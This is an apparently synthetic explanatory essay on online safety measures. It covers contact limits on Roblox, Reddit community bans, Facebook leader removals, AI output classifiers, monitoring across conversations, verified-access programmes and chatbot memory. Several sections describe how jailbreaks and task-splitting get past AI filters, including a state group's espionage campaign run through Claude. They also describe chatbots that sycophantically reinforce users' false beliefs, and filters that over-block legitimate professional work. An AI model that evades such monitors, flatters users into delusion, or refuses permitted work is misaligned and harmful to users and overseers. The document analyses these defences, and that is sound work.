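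Sites that sell adult content have a standard remedy for such errors, called a challenge age. They require a document from anyone who looks younger than, say, 25, so that the mistakes fall on young adults. This doesn't transfer easily to chat between peers. Whether Roblox treats doubtful cases as adults or as children, it will put some children and adults together. To avoid that, it would have to withhold chat from everyone near an age boundary until they produced better proof, and many 15-year-olds have no identity document. Any service that treats minors differently faces the same difficulty, including the chatbot company Character.AI.

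People who want to deceive the age check have easier methods than hoping for an error. Roblox acknowledges that users can borrow someone else's account or swap devices with a sibling. It looks for accounts whose play doesn't fit their stated age and may ask those users for another check. CaraComp's *Roblox Age Verification Face* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-recognition software, repeats reports that verified logins sell for about $4. The source is weak, but if the price is roughly right, the check would deter few determined adults.

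### Links that the chat limit missed

In September 2025, Roblox made nine safety commitments to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, including a restriction on unsolicited contact from adults. When eSafety's staff tested the service in 2026, they found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could also read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games. Anyone on the platform could see a child's account name, interests and list of connections.

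The age bands restricted chat, but adults had other ways to find or reach a child. A visible friends list carries no messages, but it helps a groomer by showing which friends he can claim to know.

Roblox maintained that it was meeting its legal obligations, but in August 2026 it gave a court-enforceable undertaking to stop adults from contacting children they don't know without parental consent, make children's accounts private by default, and pay for an outside audit that includes its age estimation. It had three months to make the changes. By then it had also introduced separate accounts for younger users worldwide, with all communication off by default for ages five to eight.

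### What UK and EU rules ask for

In the UK, Ofcom set the rules on who can contact children in its illegal harms codes under the Online Safety Act, which are separate from its codes protecting children from harmful content. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* lists the defaults for services on which users connect with each other. Accounts not connected to a child should not be able to send the child direct messages. Other users should not see the child's location or connections, and the service should not suggest that they add the child.

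A provider can adopt different measures if it can show that they meet the same duty, and Meta has used this option. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, agreed to all of the regulator's anti-grooming measures, while Meta had not agreed to the one on suggested connections. Meta already withholds such suggestions from adults it finds suspicious. Ofcom's measure would also cover adults with no record of suspicious behaviour, and Ofcom has the better case given what the 2019 figures showed about recommendations.

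The minister Ian Murray laid Ofcom's amended codes before Parliament on 16 November (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The codes would let providers either apply the limits on contact from strangers to all users or use "highly effective" age checks to find the children who need those limits. Applying the limits to everyone would avoid the problem of estimating ages but would make it harder for adults to meet one another. The amendments were not yet in force in early December 2026.

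In its 2025 guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission similarly recommends that platforms set minors' accounts to private by default, which hides their information and posts from people they aren't connected with. The guidelines are voluntary and exempt micro and small enterprises. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission guidelines on the protection of minors* explains that the guidelines still serve as a reference for judging whether a platform complies with Article 28.

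### Whether fewer children come to harm

There is no good public evidence that any of these limits has reduced grooming. When Ofcom asked Roblox for its assessment of the age checks, the company said it was still working out their overall impact. Ofcom says it is evaluating this too. In its surveys, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds said in late 2025 that they had recently come across harmful content, about the same as that spring. But that question was about what children see, and most of Roblox's and Snap's changes came later.

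Police figures are also hard to interpret. Ofcom cites the children's charity NSPCC, which counted a record 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in the UK in a year. Where police could identify the platform, Snapchat accounted for 40%, WhatsApp for 9%, and Facebook and Instagram together for 9%. Recorded offences can rise because more children report them or because more adults offend. The platform shares also don't show where the adult and child met.

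That matters because grooming moves between apps. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, told DW that predators contact children in online games and then move them to private messaging services. A case that began on Roblox may therefore be counted under Snapchat. Nobody appears to have measured how much grooming the new limits have displaced to other services. In principle, limiting first contact should displace less than banning one kind of message, because an adult who never meets a child in the game cannot invite that child elsewhere. He can still look for a different child on a service with weaker limits.

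Moderation also works well when an adult tries to move a child to another app, because the move usually requires a username or phone number, which a filter can recognise in a single message. Roblox does not encrypt its chats, and Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that the platform can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. An adult who keeps trying may eventually get through, but each failed attempt gives the platform a warning it can act on. Chat was off for everybody in the United Arab Emirates, where Roblox's Arabic moderation remained weak.

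Young people lose something when strangers can't reach them, though there are no figures for this either. According to *Omegle, the anonymous video chat site, shuts down after 14 years*, K-Brooks wrote that people had used Omegle to get advice from impartial outsiders and to relieve loneliness. A gay teenager in a hostile family may have good reason to want an older confidant whom nobody at home knows, and a rule that exempts only trusted friends or parent-approved contacts helps that teenager least. Defaults that block incoming messages do less harm than age bands, because the teenager can still choose to follow someone and start the conversation. The ban on social media for under-16s that the UK government announced in June 2026 would remove that choice on the services it covers, and would also cut under-16s off from other teenagers there.

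## Closing communities on Reddit and removing group leaders on Facebook

The limits on Instagram and Roblox keep apart people who should not meet. Platforms also host groups whose members want to meet, and some of those groups exist to spread hatred. Each Reddit forum, or subreddit, works as a shared store because every member can read what every other member writes. The racist subreddit r/CoonTown had 3,347 regular contributors in 2015, which makes about 11 million one-way links if each contributor is linked to every other. Closing the forum removes all these links at once, while deleting a post leaves them open.

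### Reddit's 2015 ban

In 2015 Reddit closed several subreddits under a new policy against harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied two of them, r/CoonTown and r/fatpeoplehate. r/fatpeoplehate had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule photographs of overweight people. Reddit let members of both forums keep their accounts, so the researchers could see what they did next.

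Activity fell across Reddit that summer, after the company fired a popular employee and moderators shut more than 2,000 forums in protest, so comparing members' activity before and after the closure would have been misleading. The researchers therefore paired each of 25,558 members with a similar user who had not posted in the closed forum. They drew these controls from other subreddits that the members often used, and matched them on account age, number of posts and the votes their comments had received. They then compared the change among members with the change among controls, a method called difference-in-differences.

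To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the 100 words most distinctive of each forum. Raters then read examples of each word in context and kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their controls. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Members who stayed posted about as often as their controls, but the gap in hate word use between them and their controls shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. Measured with the full lists of 100 words, the gap shrank by 82% and 59%.

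Part of that fall is automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that the study's pre-ban figures included posts inside the banned forums, which had to disappear from the later figures even if no member behaved differently elsewhere. This weakens the claim that members changed their habits, but it matters less to Reddit, which mainly needed to know whether the hate speech would reappear in other forums.

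Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested that separately. They identified 1,201 subreddits where members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 where members of r/CoonTown did. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users wrote significantly more hate words there than earlier trends predicted. The researchers suggest that those subreddits' rules and moderators may have restrained the newcomers.

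### The mass ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020 Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits, on both the far left and the far right. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly 17,000 regular users of the 15 most popular of these. It used Detoxify, a program that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, to score only the comments these users wrote outside the closed forums, before and after the ban. This avoids the automatic fall in the 2015 study.

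In the next seven months, 15.6% of the users posted nothing on Reddit. Among those who stayed, median toxicity fell by 6.6%, from 0.137 to 0.128. However, 5% of users became much more toxic, with their scores rising by more than 0.1. The paper describes this as an increase of over 70%, but that percentage is relative to the whole group's median, not to each user's own earlier score.

The study had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added one of about 17,000 users from three large general forums. Only about 2% of them stopped posting, which suggests that the ban caused most of the departures among the users it affected. After allowing for the trend in the comparison group, toxicity fell by 4.1%.

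The comparison also supports the finding of a backlash. In each general forum, at most 0.22% of users changed in toxicity by more than 0.25, compared with nearly 6% in one of the closed forums. In most of the closed forums, the increases outweighed the decreases. The damage was probably limited, because few people became both more toxic and more active.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko got different results from a much larger dataset that covered nearly all public Reddit comments from 2020. They compared about 189,000 people who had commented in 112 of the closed forums with users elsewhere on the site. The closed forums' users were no more likely than the others to leave Reddit, and the most active of them commented 5% to 10% more in other forums. The way the two studies chose users could explain the different results. Cima and colleagues studied people who had commented in a closed forum every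 month for four months, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted departures among everyone who had commented in one at least once in three months. Many of these casual visitors may hardly have noticed the ban.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that former members of the closed forums used about 20% fewer slurs in other forums, even relative to other people in the same discussions. This is much larger than the 4.1% fall in toxicity scores, probably because those scores also count ordinary swearing and insults, which Reddit had not banned. Counting slurs fits the ban's purpose better, though it misses politely expressed hatred.

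They also checked whether the old groups had re-formed elsewhere on Reddit. Former members replied to one another more often for about a week after the ban, partly to discuss it, and then their reply rate returned to its earlier trend. But the new rule applied to the whole site, and the threat of further closures may have made former members more careful. None of these studies can separate that effect from the effect of losing the forums.

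### Where the communities went

Those studies measure displacement within Reddit but can't track users who leave the site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, an unmoderated copy of Reddit. They concluded that Reddit had made its banned communities "someone else's problem" and probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, many of whom held anti-feminist views. The researchers fitted trends to the 120 days before and after each move and measured the gap between the two trends at the move. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald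 and 73% for r/Incels. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers.

The average participant posted more often on the new sites because less active members had dropped out. To check whether the bans had made committed members more active, the researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites, and found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move.

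Among the matched users of r/The_Donald who wrote toxic posts in both periods, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%. There was no significant change for r/Incels. The common summary that banned communities become smaller but more extreme therefore fits only one of the two communities.

Even for r/The_Donald, the total amount of toxic material may have fallen. Among posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as "leftists", the toxic share rose to 1.42 times its earlier level. If the same increase applied to all posts, whose number fell to 0.45 times its earlier level, there would be 0.45 × 1.42, or 64%, as many toxic posts as before. The study did not measure what the posts led people to do, so it does not show whether harm also fell.

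Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Reddit had given these communities an audience but had also moderated them. The communities lost both when they moved, which could explain why activity fell in both communities and toxicity rose in one. A measure that changes the topology of one platform can therefore put a group beyond the reach of output moderation.

Advance notice may also help a community to move. Reddit "quarantined" r/The_Donald, hiding it from search results and showing visitors a warning, eight months before it stopped most users from posting there. The forum's moderators used the time to build a backup site and advertise it to members. Reddit closed r/Incels only two weeks after quarantining it, and that community lost a larger share of its posts. These cases suggest that a platform should act before a replacement is ready, although two cases can't show that the longer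 notice caused the difference.

The group's purpose seems to matter too. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit closed in 2018. They estimate that 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's users left Reddit entirely and joined Voat, compared with 32% of the QAnon users. The QAnon users also rebuilt more of their old connections on Voat than chance would explain, unlike r/fatpeoplehate's users. Among people who moved, the share of messages that were toxic rose after the move from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate and from 21% to 30% for QAnon.

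The 32% may be too high because it is based on the assumption that the surge of new accounts in Voat's QAnon forums came from people who had posted in the Reddit forum. Some of the accounts may have belonged to subscribers who had only read it. Voat was also much larger in 2018 than in 2015, so the QAnon users had a more active site to move to.

The most direct way to measure displacement is to track the same people across many sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) did this with two panels totalling 112,705 people in the US. Parler, a fringe social network, was offline for about six weeks in early 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. Similar sites such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media went up.

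Parler's users had already chosen a fringe network and had close substitutes for it. Members of a closed subreddit could stay on Reddit for everything else, so they had less reason to move. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) similarly found that people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay on Gettr, another alternative network, than people who could still use both. Closing a forum but leaving its members' accounts open may therefore displace less activity than banning the members, though no study has compared the two directly.

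### Removing the leaders on Facebook

A few central accounts often hold a Facebook group together. Removing such a hub, whether a person or an AI agent, cuts many links at once. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) examined six operations in which Facebook removed core members of hate organisations. Each operation removed several hundred accounts together, so that no leader remained to help the others regroup. Both researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

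The study followed the removed members' audience, who kept their own accounts. This audience included people who had interacted with a removed member in the previous month or had seen more than four of the removed members' posts. The researchers sampled 10% of them, or 26,359 people.

Facebook carried out the six operations on different dates, so audiences whose leaders were still active could be compared with those whose leaders had been removed. This design works only if the dates were unrelated to how the audiences were behaving. Thomas and Wahedi say the dates depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence to identify the members. The main comparison covered 44 days. For a longer comparison of 73 days, they added Facebook users with similar interests who had not been part of the audiences.

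Before the removals, audience members saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, according to Facebook's classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, or about 10% less. The number still fell when the researchers excluded the removed members' own posts, so the audience was also seeing less hatred from other people. The amount of hateful content that audience members wrote also fell slightly, but they wrote less of everything, and the hateful share of their comments did not change.

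At first, the removals led the people who had viewed the leaders' posts most to see and write more hateful content and to interact more with the rest of the audience. In the longer comparison, they too saw and wrote less hateful content than they would have without the removals. People on the edge of the audience showed no backlash at any stage.

The data come only from Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that the leaders' closest followers would not have become more active on Facebook if they could easily have found the leaders elsewhere. That is plausible for the first few weeks. The later decline is harder to interpret, because the data would show the same decline if those followers had found the leaders on another app and taken their hostility there. The result for people on the edge of the audience is more convincing, because they had the weakest ties to the organisation and so the least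 reason to follow it to another app. They were also the people the organisation still had to win over.

### The judgement behind a closure

Unlike a forwarding limit, a closure depends on content. Reddit and Facebook first had to decide which communities were hateful, the same kind of judgement a moderator makes about a post. They could make it more carefully, with months of evidence about a group instead of a few seconds for each message, but they had to make it repeatedly. According to Monti and colleagues, members of r/fatpeoplehate tried to create more than 99 replacement subreddits. Reddit had to recognise and close each of them, so the change in topology lasted only because moderation continued.

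Closing a whole community also removes its harmless conversations. Among the users Monti and colleagues followed to Voat, a classifier rated about 71% of the average user's messages on r/fatpeoplehate as not toxic, and 79% on r/GreatAwakening. Some of these messages would have been harmless, but a calmly worded post can also mock a stranger's photograph or promote a conspiracy theory. A filter that judged each post separately would probably have left many such posts up.

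Quarantine is a milder alternative to closing a community. Cima and colleagues review research on the quarantine of r/The_Donald. One group of researchers found less activity and toxicity but more political polarisation, while others found little change in racist and misogynistic comments.

None of these studies compares closing a forum with deleting its hateful posts one by one. Reddit could read everything in these forums, so it could have deleted those posts instead, which might have removed much of the open abuse. Deletion would have done less to stop recruitment, because newcomers could still have found the forum and met its members. After r/The_Donald moved to its own site, its daily number of newcomers fell by about 30% from its earlier average, and the drop was larger for r/Incels.

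## Output filters in private chats, and misuse split into parts

The case for output moderation is strongest in private chats with a chatbot. Closing a forum separates people who would otherwise meet, but when someone privately asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the only link is between the user and the model. Cutting that link would also end the user's harmless conversations, while a filter can block just the dangerous answer. The filter can also act before the user has read anything, which moderators on Reddit or Facebook rarely manage, and the company can read both sides of the conversation, which WhatsApp can't.

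### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The filter consists of two language models added to the main one. The input classifier checks the user's message and blocks it if it appears to seek restricted information. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if this score passes a threshold.

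The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted topics. In the version for chemical weapons, users may ask about the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each topic. Software then translates them, rewords them and combines them with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The classifiers learn from these examples, so developers can cover a new danger by extending the list and retraining.

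The 2025 results come from two versions of the filter. About 183 people, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past the first version and obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

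The second version was practical to deploy. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the human attacks on it.

A filter that misses many harmful answers can still obstruct a project that needs several of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate that the most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting all N answers is then 0.6^N, or about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. This simplified version of a calculation by Sharma and colleagues assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field, would break that assumption because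 an attacker who got past the filter once could do so at every step. This is why the testers' rewards were for universal jailbreaks.

### The successor, and how companies screen current models

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design that arose because each classifier read only half of the exchange. Some attacks hid the request from the input classifier, and others produced answers that looked harmless without the question. The new classifier reads the question and answer together.

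Reading everything this way takes more compute, so the final system works in two stages. A probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores.

| | Previous system | 2026 production system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that testers found | 13 in about 695,000 attempts | 1 in about 198,000 attempts |
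| Ordinary requests refused | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Computing cost of the filter | 100% | 3.5% |

The new system clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the previous system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

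Anthropic screens its most capable public models more strictly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the filters to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, so the filters also control which model a user can reach. The company wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

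Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there. So a filter can refuse very little of a company's total traffic and still make the product nearly useless to one profession.

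OpenAI also combines several defences. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes in *Risky Business* how OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse dangerous biology requests, monitored conversations automatically and could suspend accounts. The need for such defences has since grown. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack.

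### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) disclosed a case that filters checking one exchange at a time were poorly suited to stop. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own and lied about who it was.

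Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of the group's sustained activity, and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. A stricter filter might have stopped some of the group's tasks, but it would also have stopped companies from testing their own networks, because much of that work looks the same.

Chat services normally keep users' conversations apart, so a harmful answer can't spread from one user to another as a rumour does on WhatsApp. But the same separation limits a filter that checks one conversation at a time. If an attacker splits a harmful project across several conversations, the conversations form a star with him at the centre, and he can combine answers that the filter checked only separately.

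Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how much this separation helps an attacker. In 1,080 trials, they gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects in three ways. A trial succeeded if the answers together supplied at least half of what the project needed.

| How the models received the parts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| In successive messages of one conversation | 26% |
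| Each in a separate conversation | 37.4% |

Refusals accounted for fewer of the failures when the conversations were separate, which suggests that the models had less evidence of the overall aim. Dividing roles among a team of agents can reduce refusals in a similar way. But separate conversations gave no meaningful advantage against two of the nine models, gpt-5.4 and gemini-2.5-pro. The averages cover only two projects, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in general.

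### Analysing many conversations together

A company can keep users' conversations apart and still monitor them together. The simplest way is to check each account's history. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic was removing users who persistently tried to jailbreak Claude. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a more general "stateful" defence, in which the company stores an account's past questions and answers and blocks the user if together these are evidence of misuse.

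Deciding what to remember is hard because a part may look harmless until a matching part appears weeks later. In a running average of how suspicious an account looks, hundreds of ordinary answers would outweigh a few important ones. Isak and Dressman propose keeping a checklist for each account instead. For a phishing operation, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, the list might include a form that captures passwords and code that sends email. Conversations can tick items but never untick them, so harmless chats can't dilute the evidence. The system flags an account once a set share of the items for any one kind of attack is ticked.

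Experts have to write these checklists in advance, and an honest security tester may match the same items as a criminal. The method also assumes that the attacker uses only one account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to remove the last limitation. Their system scores each request for suspicion and groups similar requests, regardless of who sent them. When a request looks suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the related requests together. About 99% of traffic skips this slow step.

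They hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared their system with a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, when each wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 81% to 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for the standard monitor at a similar rate of false refusals.

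The advantage is modest, and it narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A false refusal rate of 1.47% is also high for a large service, since it would affect 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A company could more sensibly use such a monitor to choose which accounts to investigate than to refuse requests automatically. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem, since an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence.

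All these methods require the company to store or analyse what users write. Until June 2026, some businesses could use any Claude model under agreements that Anthropic would retain none of their conversations. Since then, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations, for example when automated systems flag them, and a log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

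Anthropic's *Covered models* makes an exception to the rule for some business customers, who can use models up to Fable 5.2 without storage for a limited time, although the real-time filters still check their traffic. The 30-day limit also helps patient attackers, because text from the first month of a long project may be deleted by the third. A checklist could in principle be kept longer than the text and reveal less about the user, though a note that someone has produced half of a phishing kit is itself sensitive.

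Companies can also analyse conversations in bulk without staff reading each one. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that found automated spam operations spread over multiple accounts. The system removes personal details, groups similar conversations, discards small groups and has a model check its summaries for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can still extract private information from such summaries. A monitor that reads everyone's conversations is a hub, so a leak there can expose people who are otherwise unconnected.

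### Verified access to cybersecurity and biology models

Tracking accounts works better if attackers can't easily open new ones. In verified-access programmes, a company checks who a user is, and sometimes what work they do, before loosening its filters or giving them access to a more capable model. This is a topological measure, because two people can send the same request and reach different models. In May 2025 Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand and exempting them from its classifiers.

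The terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of early December, set three levels of access for security work:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
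| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Red Team applicants need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or test reports, and the US government helps review applications for the top level. Anthropic still prohibits some uses at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and it requires most members to accept data storage. The programme adds identity checks but keeps the filters and cross-conversation analysis.

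The terms also restrict indirect access. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models on behalf of clients. If it runs a managed service, its clients receive finished work but can't send prompts or see the model's raw output. Roblox's age bands did not block indirect contact, since an adult could reach younger children through a 16-year-old.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI makes organisations' application answers part of their contract. Since September, individual members have also needed a passkey tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes a verified account harder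 to steal or share, and members without one return to ordinary access.

Access for biologists has been narrower. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions and acknowledges that standard safeguards can obstruct useful research. In August 2026, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic still limited most biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models, while a programme developed with the US government enrolled its first participants. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to its stronger Mythos models with looser biology filters.

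Some security workers object to these checks. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks that banks run on customers, and questions whether the company wants to prevent harm or to avoid liability for it. Who loses access matters more than the company's motive. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and having customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. A hospital's security team could therefore be refused because of its country's laws. Independent researchers can get only the lowest level of access, however skilled they are. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity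 that breaks its policies.

Identity rules can also cut off far more people than intended when a company can't check identity. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

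The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. For tasks like these, a person without access to one company's best model can use a model from another company. Verification can prevent more harm when the restricted model can do something that no freely available model can, but that advantage may last only months.

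A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions either. An approved employee can misuse the model, and a state intelligence service may be able to work through a real company with genuine certificates. Identity checks probably deter ordinary criminals more than groups like GTG-1002. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many attacks these programmes have prevented or how many legitimate defenders they have turned away.

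## Long conversations and persistent memory in ChatGPT and Character.AI

Anthropic's weapons classifiers screen for answers that would be dangerous no matter who read them. A chatbot can also harm one person through hundreds of answers that would each pass such a filter. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister has been cold to him, and it replies that his hurt is understandable. Over the next month he tells it about a cancelled lunch and an unanswered call, and it takes his side each time. He ends up convinced that his family has turned against him, although a sympathetic friend might have given any one of those answers.

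*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2025) mentions a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

The more answers a user reads, the more likely they also are to see a rare bad one. If one answer in a thousand gets past the filter and encourages a dangerous belief, a user who reads ten answers has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and a user who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance. These figures assume a constant risk per answer, but the risk may rise as a conversation goes on.

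The relevant links run from earlier messages to later ones. Within a conversation, the app normally sends the model the earlier exchange along with each new message, so a flattering answer becomes part of the model's input for its next reply. Persistent memory extends these links to later conversations.

### What ChatGPT remembers

A language model does not by itself retain anything between conversations. The app stores text about the user and gives the model the relevant parts along with a new message. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving short notes during conversations, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats without the user asking. A more capable version followed in June 2026, first for paying users in the US. This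 version also updates old information, for example by recording a planned trip to Singapore as a past one after the date has passed.

By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory could draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve the response, rather than searching all of these sources for every answer.

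Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and some answers list the chats or files that contributed to them. Neither is complete, so a user can't fully check what influenced an answer. Deleting something may also take several steps, because the same fact can be in more than one place:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any separate note saved from it |
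| Deletes a saved note | ChatGPT stops using the note | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The original chat, file or email |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising answers from memory | Past chats, and limited use of context for safety |

OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. This protection depends on the model recognising what is sensitive, and the memory help page still warns that such information can appear in memory if a user shares it. Jing and colleagues describe how text that an outsider plants in memory can also persist there. Such text can do more damage if several people or agents share the memory.

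### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Jain and colleagues tested whether a user's conversation history makes models more sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice on disputes, with and without this history, and had another model judge whether each answer told the person asking that they had done anything wrong.

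In some runs the advising model received the participant's conversation, and in others it received a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those commercial chatbots keep. The profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, a larger effect than the conversation had on each of these models. The conversation raised agreement by 25% for Llama 4 Scout, but the profile had no significant effect on it. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

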